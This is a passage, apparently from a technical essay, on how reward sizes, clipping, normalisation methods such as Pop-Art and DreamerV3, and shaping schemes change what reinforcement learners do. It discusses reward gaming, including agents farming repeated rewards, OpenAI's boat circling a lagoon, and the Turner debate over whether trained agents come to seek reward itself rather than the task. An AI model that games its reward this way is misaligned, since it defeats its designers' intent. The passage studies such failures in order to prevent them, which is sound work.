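Subtracting a constant from every reward encourages exploration instead. Sun and colleagues tested this in a maze where the agent earned 1 for reaching the opposite corner and 0 before that. A Q-learner with the lowered rewards learned to reach the goal faster than one that explored through random choices or a bonus for rarely visited states. The agent gets such a bonus only after trying something new, whereas lowering the rewards makes untried actions look better in advance.

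The caution that comes from adding a constant can be useful when an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. Such an agent can't test untried actions, so it can't discover when it has overestimated one. Sun and colleagues report that adding a constant improved existing methods in this setting.

### Superstitious pigeons

Skinner thought he had seen something similar in animals. In *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), he described giving hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed distinct habits, such as turning in circles or swinging the head from side to side. He suggested that the food happened to arrive just after a bird made some movement, and that the bird then made that movement more often, so the next delivery was more likely to follow it too.

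A policy-gradient learner without a baseline behaves as Skinner described. If sinking the ship and taking the hit both earned 10, the gunner would become 99 per cent likely to repeat whichever it tried first. With a baseline of 10, it would learn nothing from either and would keep choosing each half the time.

The pigeons probably did not learn this way. In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded what the birds did throughout the time between deliveries. Different birds developed similar routines. They moved about in various ways after eating, and most pecked as the next delivery approached. Pecking became common even though the birds had usually been doing something else when the early deliveries arrived. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that much of this behaviour was the pigeon's typical response to expecting food, and that accidental pairings could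 not explain it.

### Do trained agents seek reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* draws a more general lesson from the way reward strengthens whatever came before it. The essay argues that it is a mistake to treat reward as the thing a trained agent wants. In Turner's view, reward is a signal that changes the agent, or "chisels cognitive grooves" into it. A note added in 2023 says the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which do not learn a model of the environment.

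In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The AI may later work out that it could press the button itself. But training has strengthened its habits for dealing with rubbish, so it has no particular reason to want the button pressed.

Turner argues that convergence theorems, which guarantee that the agent will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, don't rule this out, because they assume far more exploration than a real agent could manage. Similarly, someone who never takes a drug doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it might be.

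The gunner that settled on the hit earned 10 in game after game when it could have earned 20. To predict its behaviour, it would have helped to know which action it tried first, not which one earned more. The convergence theorem applied to the four-armed bandit, yet at the highest learning rate three runs in ten were still stuck after a million steps.

Critics replied that training also favours some ways of choosing actions over others. Suppose one agent understands its situation and takes whatever actions it expects to be rewarded, while another tries to complete the task. The first will earn more reward whenever the two aims conflict, so training should gradually favour it. Limited exploration would prevent this only if the two aims never conflicted in the situations the agent met during training.

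Turner anticipates part of this objection. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, training favours agents that care about the goal as much as it favours agents that care about reward. Evolution similarly selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care about many other things. The critics thought this comparison weak, because much besides reward learning shapes what people want. Others accepted the argument for some algorithms but doubted that it applied to all of them. For example, an agent that plans ahead by predicting its rewards comes much closer to seeking reward than the gunner does.

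Lock-in can't settle this disagreement, because it happens when an agent stops trying the better action, and the critics are concerned with agents that do find a way to earn more reward. OpenAI's boat found such a way when it discovered the lagoon, and it kept circling there, as the critics would expect. The locked-in gunner is also too simple to test the claim about what agents want. Its whole policy is two numbers, so it can't represent reward as a goal, whereas a large network might.

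## How learning algorithms rescale the rewards they are given

So far, the gunner has learned from exactly the rewards its designer wrote. Training software often changes those rewards, or the returns calculated from them, before the agent learns. The main purpose is to let one learning rate work on tasks whose rewards differ by factors of thousands. Some of these changes preserve the ratio of h to W, but others can change which policy is best.

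Suppose the designer gives 1 point for a hit and 100 for sinking the ship. The ratio is 0.01, well below the break-even size of 0.049. Farming hits forever returns about 20 points and sinking the ship returns 100, so the gunner should sink it.

### Clipping

DQN, a Q-learner with a neural network that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, learned to play a wide range of Atari games with the same settings. Scores in those games vary enormously, so the program cut off every reward at −1 and 1:

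clipped reward = max(−1, min(1, r))

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man earns up to 1,600 points, while no reward in Pong is larger than 1. After clipping, the largest reward in either game is 1, and the agent maximises the number of rewards it collects instead of its total points.

After clipping, the gunner earns 1 for either a hit or a sinking. Farming hits still returns about 20, but sinking the ship returns only 1. Clipping has raised the ratio of the hit reward to the sinking reward from a safe 0.01 to 1, which is about 20 times the break-even ratio. The designer could have avoided this by dividing both rewards by 100 beforehand, because clipping doesn't change rewards of 0.01 and 1.

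Reward clipping worked well on Atari games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the design of the games, many of which suit an agent that collects as many rewards as it can, whatever their size. In the paper's comparison of rescaling methods, clipping produced a clearly higher mean score than the alternatives.

DQN also clipped the error in each Q-learning update to between −1 and 1. This does not change the rewards, but it can still distort the estimates when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a long shot sinks the ship one time in ten, for 100 points, and the game ends either way. The shot is worth 10 points on average. With clipped errors, a sinking raises the estimate by only α, while each of the nine misses lowers it by α times the estimate. The estimate therefore settles near 1/9, or 0.11, about a ninth of the estimate for a certain hit worth 1 point.

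### Dividing by a running standard deviation

A gentler method divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards so far. *HEPPO-GAE* (2025) describes a version for PPO that also subtracts the running mean. The program can update both figures after each reward without storing the earlier ones:

μₙ = μₙ₋₁ + (rₙ − μₙ₋₁)/n

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + (rₙ − μₙ₋₁)(rₙ − μₙ)

σₙ = √(Sₙ/n)

scaled reward = (rₙ − μₙ)/σₙ

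Division alone preserves the ratio of h to W, because it shrinks or enlarges both by the same factor. But that factor changes as the agent improves:

| Rewards so far | Standard deviation | Hit after division | Sinking after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hit on one step in 10, no sinkings | 0.3 | 3.3 | None yet |
| The same, plus one sinking in 1,000 steps | 3.2 | 0.32 | 32 |
| Three hits and one sinking every 20 steps | 21.8 | 0.046 | 4.6 |

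A hit always earns a hundredth as much as a sinking, but its scaled reward falls about seventyfold during training. As a result, an entropy bonus of fixed weight that hardly mattered at first can later outweigh the reward for a hit. The scaled rewards are also largest, relative to the rewards the designer set, at the start of training, when large updates are most likely to cause lock-in.

Subtracting the mean reward can change which policy is best in a game that ends. Suppose a hit earns 6 points, which is above the break-even size, so that farming returns 122 and sinking the ship returns 100. Farming earns an average of 1.2 points per step. Once the program subtracts this average from every reward, farming returns about 2 and sinking the ship returns 99. The change happens to help here, but in a task where most rewards are penalties, the mean is negative, and subtracting it gives the agent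 a bonus for every step it delays the end.

Other programs standardise returns instead of rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to each, then doesn't change what ordinary policy gradient learns. The proof for addition requires the added constants to sum to the same total for every return, which they don't when some games last longer than others.

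Dividing by the standard deviation also causes trouble when rewards hardly vary, because the divisor is then close to zero. *Part I* (2025) found that this made updates far too large when a language model earned nearly the same reward for every answer. However, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) warns that without the division, large rewards can make the updates explode and small ones can slow learning.

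### Pop-Art

Neural networks are especially sensitive to the size of the values they are trained to predict. With plain gradient descent, the update to a network's earlier layers depends on the prediction error multiplied by the weights in the last layer. Both grow in proportion to the returns, so doubling the returns quadruples those updates.

Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore normalised the target of each update, which for a Q-learner is Y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Their method, Pop-Art, trains the network to predict

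(Y − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are a running mean and standard deviation of the targets. To get an estimate in points, the program multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ.

On its own, this creates a new problem. Whenever μ or σ changes, every estimate in points changes too, including those that were already right. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment. If w stands for that layer's weights and c for its constant term, then

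w ← wσ/σ_new

c ← (σc + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

Suppose the network's estimate for a state is 0.30 points, with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation σ = 1. A run of large returns then moves μ to 5 and σ to 10. The adjustment changes the network's output from 0.30 to −0.47, so the estimate in points is still 10 × (−0.47) + 5 = 0.30. Because the agent chooses actions by estimates in the designer's original points, the ratio of h to W stays the same.

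The running estimates use a fixed step size β, which keeps every normalised target within √((1 − β)/β) of zero, however large the reward. For β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100.

Van Hasselt and colleagues showed why preserving the outputs matters in a small test. They trained a network to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into ordinary ones, and once every 1,000 examples they showed it 65,535. Without normalisation, the learning rate had to be so low to limit the disruption from the large number that the network hardly improved on the small ones. Normalising the targets allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but each large number then spoiled the predictions for the small ones. Pop-Art kept the higher rate and avoided most of the damage. A gunner that scores many hits and an occasional sinking gives its network a similar mix of small and large targets.

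### What changed in the Atari games without clipping

The same researchers then trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games with clipping, without clipping, and with Pop-Art instead. They measured the typical size of the updates in each game. Without clipping, the sizes varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 95 per cent of the games, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than two.

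Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score was only 0.4 per cent in Pop-Art's favour, but the mean difference was 34 per cent because scores in some games changed dramatically. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained with clipped rewards valued a ghost the same as a pellet, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Scores also rose sharply in Centipede and Gopher, and fell in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

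Restoring the true ratio between rewards doesn't guarantee a higher score. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly learned to shoot the mothership, which earns many points and starts the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this result to the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, both agents considered only the next dozen or so seconds of play, which may have been too short for the Pop-Art agent to learn that advancing so fast would hurt its later score.

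The need for rescaling was even clearer when one agent had to learn all the games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), agents trained without clipping or Pop-Art learned nothing on at least half of the games. Pop-Art's running mean rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling.

### Compressing large values

Later Atari agents mostly replaced Pop-Art with compression, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The network predicts a compressed version of the return, in which large values are closer together. A common choice is

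f(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

which turns 1 into 0.42 and 100 into 9.15. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, uses a logarithm:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 100 into 4.62. DreamerV3 reverses the compression before it adds rewards or compares returns, so in a game without chance it has the same objective as an agent that never compressed rewards. If the gunner instead maximised the sum of the compressed rewards, the ratio of h to W would be 0.15 and farming would be the best policy.

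Chance makes the order of the calculation important. Take a shot that earns 100 points half the time and nothing otherwise, with the game over either way. A learner that averages the compressed outcomes and then reverses the compression gets too low a value:

| What the learner averages | Value of the shot |
|---|---|
| Points | 50 |
| Square-root compression, reversed afterwards | 30 |
| Symlog, reversed afterwards | 9 |
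| DreamerV3's bins | 50 |

With the square-root version, the gunner would prefer a certain 40 points to this shot, so compression has changed its objective. Hafner and colleagues avoid this problem for rewards and returns by having the network assign probabilities to a set of bins. The bins are spaced exponentially, but each one stands for a value in ordinary points. If they are placed where symlog is a whole number, for example, 100 falls between the bins at 53.6 and 147.4. The network learns probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495 for these bins, which give a weighted average of 100. Averaging over hits and misses in the same way gives 50, while the size of the updates depends on the probabilities and not on the points.

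DreamerV3 also scales the returns that train its policy, dividing them by max(1, S), where S is the smoothed distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. This preserves the ratio of h to W and lets the designer use the same entropy bonus weight, 0.0003, for every task.

The minimum divisor of 1 means that small returns keep their original size. Hafner and colleagues chose it because dividing by a tiny number when rewards are rare would magnify noise. With this minimum, very small rewards still influence the agent less. With W = 0.001, for example, the entropy bonus would limit the gunner to choosing a sinking over another round of repairs about 54 per cent of the time.

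DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Its developers removed one technique at a time and tested the agent on 14 of those tasks, and each removal lowered average performance. Scaling the returns and predicting them with bins were among the most important techniques, though changing how the agent learned its model of the world mattered more.

### Experiments on reward scale

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known warning about reward scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints, on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They multiplied every reward by a constant and ran each setting five times. They also repeated the experiment with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

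On HalfCheetah, the agent failed to learn with reward multipliers below 0.01. Very small multipliers severely hurt performance on both robots, while 1 or 10 often worked well, although several earlier papers had used 0.1. The results were otherwise inconsistent, and layer normalisation changed them. Five runs per setting are too few to identify a best multiplier. When Henderson and colleagues split ten identical runs of another algorithm into two groups of five, the average learning curves differed significantly.

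The failures with very small rewards may have the same cause as the trouble with high starting estimates. A new network gives random outputs of a roughly fixed size, which swamp rewards a thousand times smaller. Hafner and colleagues noticed a similar delay and removed it by starting the relevant outputs at zero. At the high end, *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) reported slow learning with rewards on a scale of about 100.

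Some more recent algorithms still have this problem. In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a Double DQN agent learned to adjust a setting of a search algorithm while it ran. The original rewards worked for problems of size 50 but not for size 100. Dividing them by the problem size raised the agent's score from 0.05 to 0.29 on a measure of how often it found good policies. But it found them early in training, and its performance later deteriorated.

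Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, ran a wider test on Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, the widely used policy-gradient method A2C scored 0.002, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. Adding Pop-Art raised the score to 0.996. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, both versions scored close to zero. This may be because Luo's Pop-Art included a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which stopped it from enlarging the smallest rewards enough.

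Luo also tested Disco103, a learning rule that a computer search had discovered. It carries a memory from one update to the next, and Luo ran it 12 times at each scale with and without that memory:

| Rewards multiplied by | Score with memory | Score without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

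The full rule worked across a millionfold range of rewards, but in a longer version of the game its score fell to 0.144 at the smallest scale, even with the memory. In Breakout, it worked at all five scales tested, with or without the memory. Sensitivity to reward scale evidently depends on the task as well as the algorithm.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026) trained a language model to write programs for graphics chips and found that the absolute size of the reward mattered less than whether the model had anything to learn from while successes were rare. Partial credit for programs that compiled gave the model an early signal.

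### Should every reward be below 1?

Designers often hear that no single reward should exceed about 1. *Agents*, a page in the manual for Unity's ML-Agents toolkit, recommends keeping the total reward from one decision to the next between −1 and 1 because larger values can make training unstable. An older Unity guide, *Environment Design Best Practices*, gave the same limit for each reward.

This advice is a sensible starting point, since default learning rates and entropy bonuses usually suit rewards of about that size. It is also supported by the fact that A2C failed when rewards were multiplied by 1,000. But Henderson and colleagues often got good results with a multiplier of 10, and Pop-Art and DreamerV3 can handle much larger rewards. The advice also sets no lower limit, although the evidence for avoiding very small rewards is at least as strong as the evidence for avoiding large ones.

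The rule also limits individual rewards, but the size of an update depends largely on returns. In one of Unity's examples, an agent earns 0.1 for every step on which it balances a ball. At γ = 0.99, those rewards can add up to a return of 10. A reward of 1 per step would still be within the rule's limit but could add up to a return of 100.

It also matters how the designer follows the rule. Dividing both 1 and 100 by 100 keeps the gunner's best policy the same, but cutting only the 100 down to 1 makes farming the best policy. Small rewards can still be badly sized relative to each other. Unity suggests a penalty of about 0.05 per step for an agent that should finish quickly, but if the gunner needed 20 steps for a sinking worth 1, the penalty would make letting the ship escape the better policy. Rewards of 0.1 for a hit and 1 for a sinking are also within the limit, but the reward for a hit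 is twice the break-even size.

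## Setting reward sizes by calculation

A designer who keeps every reward below 1 still has to decide how large the reward for a hit should be compared with the reward for a win. Potential-based shaping makes that decision unnecessary because any reward it adds is later subtracted. If the agent is to keep its reward for a hit, the designer has to limit how often the agent can earn it or calculate a safe size before training.

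### Paying for each hit once

Paying h only for the first hit on each part of the ship prevents endless farming but not detours. Suppose the gunner can either sink the ship now, or first hit an undamaged part at step 5 and then sink the ship at step 10. The detour gives the higher return when

γ⁵h + γ¹⁰W > W

With W = 1 and γ = 0.99, this means h must exceed 0.096/0.951, or about 0.10.

The limit is lower when the win is further away. If the gunner needs another 100 steps to sink the ship, a 10-step delay reduces the discounted value of the win by only 0.366 × 0.096 = 0.035, and the same detour increases the total discounted reward once h exceeds about 0.037. A reward of 0.05 could therefore cause such detours near the start of the game but not near the end.

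Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) found a similar trade-off in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*. They counted how many times a program had to update its value estimates for all the states before it could reach the goal. Rewards for subgoals reduced that number. On a line of 60 states, for example, a reward at the far end takes 59 rounds of updates to affect the estimate for the first state, while a reward on every third state takes three. But when several routes led to the goal, an agent rewarded for subgoals might miss the shortest one. With a reward only at the end, it found the shortest route but needed far more computation.

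### Why the state must record past payments

The gunner has to know which hits have already earned a reward. Suppose only one part of the ship earns a reward when hit, with h = 0.2, and a nearly sunk ship looks the same before and after the gunner collects it. Before the reward is collected, hitting that part and then sinking the ship returns 0.2 + 0.951 = 1.151, which is more than sinking it at once. Afterward, another hit returns at most 0.951, so the gunner should sink the ship, but it can't see which case it is in.

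A Q-learner in this position has one estimate for hitting in both cases. A rewarded hit can push the estimate above 1, the value of sinking, and the gunner then keeps hitting without reward until the estimate falls below 1. With α = 0.1, and counting each round of repairs as one step, an estimate of 1.1 takes about 20 unrewarded hits to fall that far. The next rewarded hit can raise it above 1 again, so the gunner never settles on a policy.

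The designer can fix this by including in the state a record of which hits have already been rewarded. If the gunner can hit four parts in any order, there are 16 possible records, so it may need up to 16 times as many estimates. If the order is fixed, there are only five possible records. In the Flag Grid, a test devised by Ng and colleagues, the agent must collect four flags in order, and the state consists of its position and the flags it has collected.

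A potential can use the same record. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even when the potential depends on all the states visited so far. The designer can therefore raise the potential each time the gunner hits a new part without giving the gunner a reason to detour.

### Cancelling the payments after a win

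ELLA, a method published in 2021, takes the payments back only when the agent succeeds. It trains agents to follow instructions such as putting a ball next to a key, and pays them for simpler steps, such as going to the ball. In the gunner's terms, if the hits come at steps t₁, t₂ and so on, and the win at step N, the winning shot earns

W − h(γ^(t₁ − N) + γ^(t₂ − N) + …)

Suppose h = 0.05 and the gunner scores hits at steps 0, 5 and 10 before sinking the ship at step 15. The deduction is 0.05 × (1.163 + 1.106 + 1.052) = 0.166, so the reward for the winning shot is 0.834. The hits have a discounted total of 0.143, and the winning shot adds 0.860 × 0.834 = 0.717, for a return of 0.860. A win at step 15 would give the same return without any rewards for hits. Successful games therefore keep their original ranking, so the gunner can't gain by delaying a win.

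Grześ's correction, which *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also describes, cancels the shaping at the end of every game, whether the agent succeeds or fails. ELLA does not cancel it in failed games because doing so would make them all return 0, and the agent might learn more slowly.

But if failed games keep their payments, they must not earn more than a win. Suppose the best policy always wins within M steps and a game contains at most n payments. A failed game then earns at most nh, and a win by the best policy returns at least γᴹW, so it is enough that

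h < γᴹW/n

If the gunner's games last up to 100 steps and four parts of the ship each give a reward once, the limit on each of these rewards is 0.366/4 = 0.09. A designer who knows that the best policy wins within 15 steps can raise the limit to 0.860/4 = 0.21. The limit also keeps the reward for the winning shot above zero in any game won within M steps.

ELLA's developers tested several sizes of subtask reward on a task with a limit of 128 steps and 36 possible subtasks. The final reward fell from 20 to 2 as the agent used up its steps. With no further knowledge, the bound gave a subtask reward of 0.015, which had little effect on learning. Assuming that the best policy needed fewer than 100 steps raised it to 0.05, and assuming 40 steps raised it to 0.25. Rewards of 0.05 and 0.25 helped the agent learn, but rewards of 3, 5 and 10 distracted it from the main task and made learning unstable.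 The developers tried nothing between 0.25 and 3 on this task, so the experiment doesn't show how far a designer could safely exceed the bound.

The bound applies to individual games, so it may not preserve the ranking of methods whose outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a quick shot sinks the ship 85 per cent of the time and returns 1 when it does, while a slower method always works and returns 0.86. The slower method is better, because the quick shot returns only 0.85 on average. But if the gunner keeps 0.10 in intermediate rewards whenever the quick shot fails, its average return rises to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.865, which is higher than the slower method's.

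### Sorting states into tiers

A designer may find it easier to say which states are better than to count hits and steps. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, sort the states into tiers from worst to best and give every state in a tier the same reward. The gunner's game has three obvious tiers: the ship has escaped, the ship is still in play, or the ship has sunk. With three tiers, the rewards must satisfy

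reward for an escape < (reward per step in play)/(1 − γ) < reward for a sinking

The middle term is the return from staying in play for ever. If the gunner sinks the ship at step t + 1 instead of step t, its return changes by

γᵗ(1 − γ) × (middle term − reward for a sinking)

This is always negative, so an earlier win is better. The same calculation for an escape always gives a positive number, so a later escape is better.

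Zhou and colleagues used these two facts to prove that the best policy under such rewards is Pareto-optimal. For the gunner, this means that no other policy can raise the chance of having sunk the ship by some point in the game, or lower the chance of having lost it by then, without making one of these chances worse at some point. The proof doesn't require the designer to know how likely any shot is to hit.

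Reward tiers need the right spacing as well as the right order. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, always ranking lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal. The resulting policy was worse than some other policy, by their definition, in 90.5 per cent of cases. In one example, the reward was −1 for the lava, −0.9 for every ordinary step and 0 for the goal. With γ = 0.9, wandering for ever gave a total discounted reward of −9, so the agent had little reason to avoid the lava.

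Even with the guarantee, the sizes of the rewards determine some choices, such as whether to accept an 8 per cent greater chance of losing for a 5 per cent better chance of winning.

For more than three tiers, the condition is stricter:

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < r_k/(1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0

The table applies the paper's five-tier example to the gunner. The scaled columns show each reward divided by the size of the largest penalty.

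| State of the ship | γ = 0.99 | Scaled | γ = 0.5 | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly sunk | −5 | −0.000001 | −5 | −0.07 |
| Damaged | −505 | −0.0001 | −15 | −0.20 |
| Fresh | −50,505 | −0.01 | −35 | −0.47 |
| Escaped | −5,050,505 | −1 | −75 | −1 |

At γ = 0.99, the penalty for one step with a damaged ship is 505, while the total penalty for staying with a nearly sunk ship forever is 500. The gunner will therefore never let a nearly sunk ship recover if it can avoid it. Because hits earn no reward, it also can't accumulate reward by hitting a ship repeatedly.

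The same spacing can stop the agent from retreating when it would help. If the gunner had to withdraw to reload, and the ship meanwhile recovered to the damaged state, the gunner would earn more reward by staying where it was, and so would never win. Tiers work only if the agent can reach the goal without dropping to a lower tier.

The large differences also cause trouble for neural networks. After scaling, sinking a nearly sunk ship at γ = 0.99 improves the reward by only a millionth. In their neural network experiments, Zhou and colleagues lowered γ to 0.5 to keep the tiers distinguishable, but a reward 10 steps away then loses 99.9 per cent of its value.

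On the Flag Grid, a Q-learner learned faster with tiered rewards than with a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 1 at the goal. When the tiers were used as a potential and the Q-value estimates started at 0, learning was orders of magnitude slower than with either of these. The potentials were negative, so the agent earned a small positive reward for staying in the same tier and had little reason to explore. Tiered rewards also did best on three tasks in which PPO learned from images, with 30 runs of each method. But in one of those tasks, learning was slower with more than five tiers, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the scaling, and five tiers worked best.

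### Choosing rewards by linear programming

In Sowerby and colleagues' method, the designer specifies the right action in every state, and a program calculates the rewards between −1 and 1 that make the smallest action gap as large as possible. The return from any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so each comparison between two actions is a linear inequality, and linear programming can solve the problem efficiently.

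Take two of the gunner's decisions, with W = 1. It should finish a nearly sunk ship instead of hitting it for another round, and it should hit a damaged ship now instead of wasting a step first. If a hit on the damaged ship allows the gunner to finish on the next step, the action gaps are

finishing: 1 − (h + 0.951) = 0.049 − h

hitting now: (1 − 0.99)(h + 0.99) = 0.0099 + 0.01h

A larger h narrows the first gap and widens the second. The smaller gap is largest at h = 0.039, where both gaps are 0.0103. This is only slightly better than at h = 0, where the smaller gap is 0.0099, because a wasted step only delays the reward for the hit.

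The program is also designed to keep the right actions best for an agent that looks less far ahead. Sowerby and colleagues define the subjective discount of a set of rewards as the lowest value to which the discount factor γ could fall from its actual value without the best policy changing along the way. In the earlier example, the gunner chooses between sinking a ship in 15 steps and letting it escape on the first, with a penalty for every step. Sinking the ship is the better choice only if γ is above about 0.97 when the penalty is 0.06, or above about 0.89 when it is 0.03. The agent still learns with the actual γ, but a lower subjective discount means the right choice depends less on distant rewards.

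They tested the idea on the grid with lava. A Q-learner trained on the usual rewards (−0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for lava) rated the correct action highest on 83,666 of 100,000 steps. With the program's rewards of −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1, the figure rose to 88,364. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than the lowest possible one.

On the line of 60 states, with γ at 0.95, Sowerby and colleagues gave the agent 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every ordinary step, and placed a subgoal on every third state. When each subgoal earned −0.7, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoal rewards. When they used the linear program to set subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal, the agent learned much faster than with equal ones.

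Equal rewards had to be so small because an agent can farm them by stepping back and forth. This lets it revisit a subgoal every two steps, while moving forward reaches a new one only every three. At the first subgoal, the goal is so far away that farming becomes the better policy once the reward for reaching a subgoal exceeds about −0.67. With a reward of −0.7, the agent should still move forward, but its action gap at the first subgoal is only about 0.01. Without subgoal rewards, the smallest action gap anywhere on the line is 0.05.

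Rising rewards, which Sowerby and colleagues compare to an annual pay rise, make moving on more attractive than going back. When the researchers let the program choose a separate reward for every state, it made all the rewards before the goal negative so that collecting them would not be more attractive to the agent than finishing.

### Comparing runs whose order is obvious

A designer can also test a proposed set of rewards by calculating the return from a few imagined runs. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this test to rewards from published work on self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine sets of rewards they could test gave a higher return to the car that crashes.

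In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox shows how easily intermediate rewards can give a car that crashes a higher return than one that stays parked. A car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing has a return of 3, while the parked car has a return of 0.

For the gunner, people would presumably agree that sinking the ship now is best, that sinking it one round later is second best, and that never sinking it is worse than either. With γ = 0.99 and games of 100 steps, the returns are:

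| Run | h = 0.02 | h = 0.06 | h = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink the ship now | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hit it once more, then sink it | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Hit it 20 times and never sink it | 0.26 | 0.78 | 1.29 |

Only h = 0.02 gives the right order. A designer who compared only the first and third runs would have approved h = 0.06, because that comparison does not reveal the reward for delaying the win. The order also depends on the discount factor. Knox and colleagues calculated returns without discounting, and any positive h then gives the second run a higher return than the first.

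The test can also cover risk. Suppose a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 4, more than it would earn by staying parked. Driving stops earning more than staying parked only when the car crashes on at least one trip in six. Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published sets of rewards. Even under the most cautious set, driving would earn more than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

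Rewards for hits also affect how much risk the gunner takes. Suppose it can either sink a fresh ship with certainty at step 15 or try a long shot that sinks the ship at once or lets it escape. With no reward for hits, the gunner should try the long shot if its chance of success is above 86 per cent. If the slower method includes three hits, at steps 0, 5 and 10, and each earns a reward of 0.02, that threshold rises to 92 per cent.

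If the penalty for a crash is raised, an untrained car may learn never to move, because it crashes often. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the car improves. Knox also warns that clipping rewards can make a penalty of 1,000,000 for a crash no larger than a reward of 1 for arriving, so the designer should repeat the comparison with the clipped rewards.

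### When the designer doesn't know the game well enough

These calculations require knowledge that designers often lack. This is the biggest problem for linear programming, which requires the right action in every state and the probabilities of all the outcomes. A designer who knew all that would have little need to train an agent. Zhou and colleagues, who include Sowerby, later called the method impractical for this reason. It is mainly useful for finding patterns in small, fully understood games, such as the advantage of rising rewards, that designers can then try in larger games.

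For the other methods, a designer can often replace missing knowledge with a cautious assumption. If the designer doesn't know how long repairs take, the safest assumption is that the gunner can score a hit on every step. When the gunner could win immediately with certainty, the limit is (1 − γ)W = 0.01, instead of 0.049 for a five-step repair. The three-tier condition also limits the reward for a step in play to 0.01 when a sinking earns 1.

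Setting intermediate rewards cautiously low slows learning. In the earlier example with noisy returns, lowering h from 0.049 to 0.01 means the gunner needs about 24 times as many tries to notice the reward for a hit. ELLA's bound has a similar drawback, since knowing that the best policy needed only 40 steps allowed intermediate rewards about 17 times larger.

Designers who don't know how often a trained agent will collect an intermediate reward should calculate its size from the fastest repetition the game allows, because a guess can make the reward too large. For example, a designer might choose h = 0.04 after watching an untrained gunner score every five steps, but the trained gunner might find a faster way to score and start farming the reward.

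It also helps to reward results instead of particular moves. In one of Knox's examples, an agent on a grid loses 1 for every move that does not lead towards the goal. The designer has to know which moves those are, and the rewards become wrong if the goal's location changes. If the agent instead loses 1 for every step until it reaches the goal, the designer does not need to know which moves lead there.

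Comparing imagined runs requires the least knowledge of the game, but it only reveals reward mistakes that show up in the runs a designer thinks of. OpenAI's designers could have compared a finished race with a crash, but they would still have missed the problem in the lagoon unless someone had thought of the boat circling there.

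## Setting reward sizes by experiment and search

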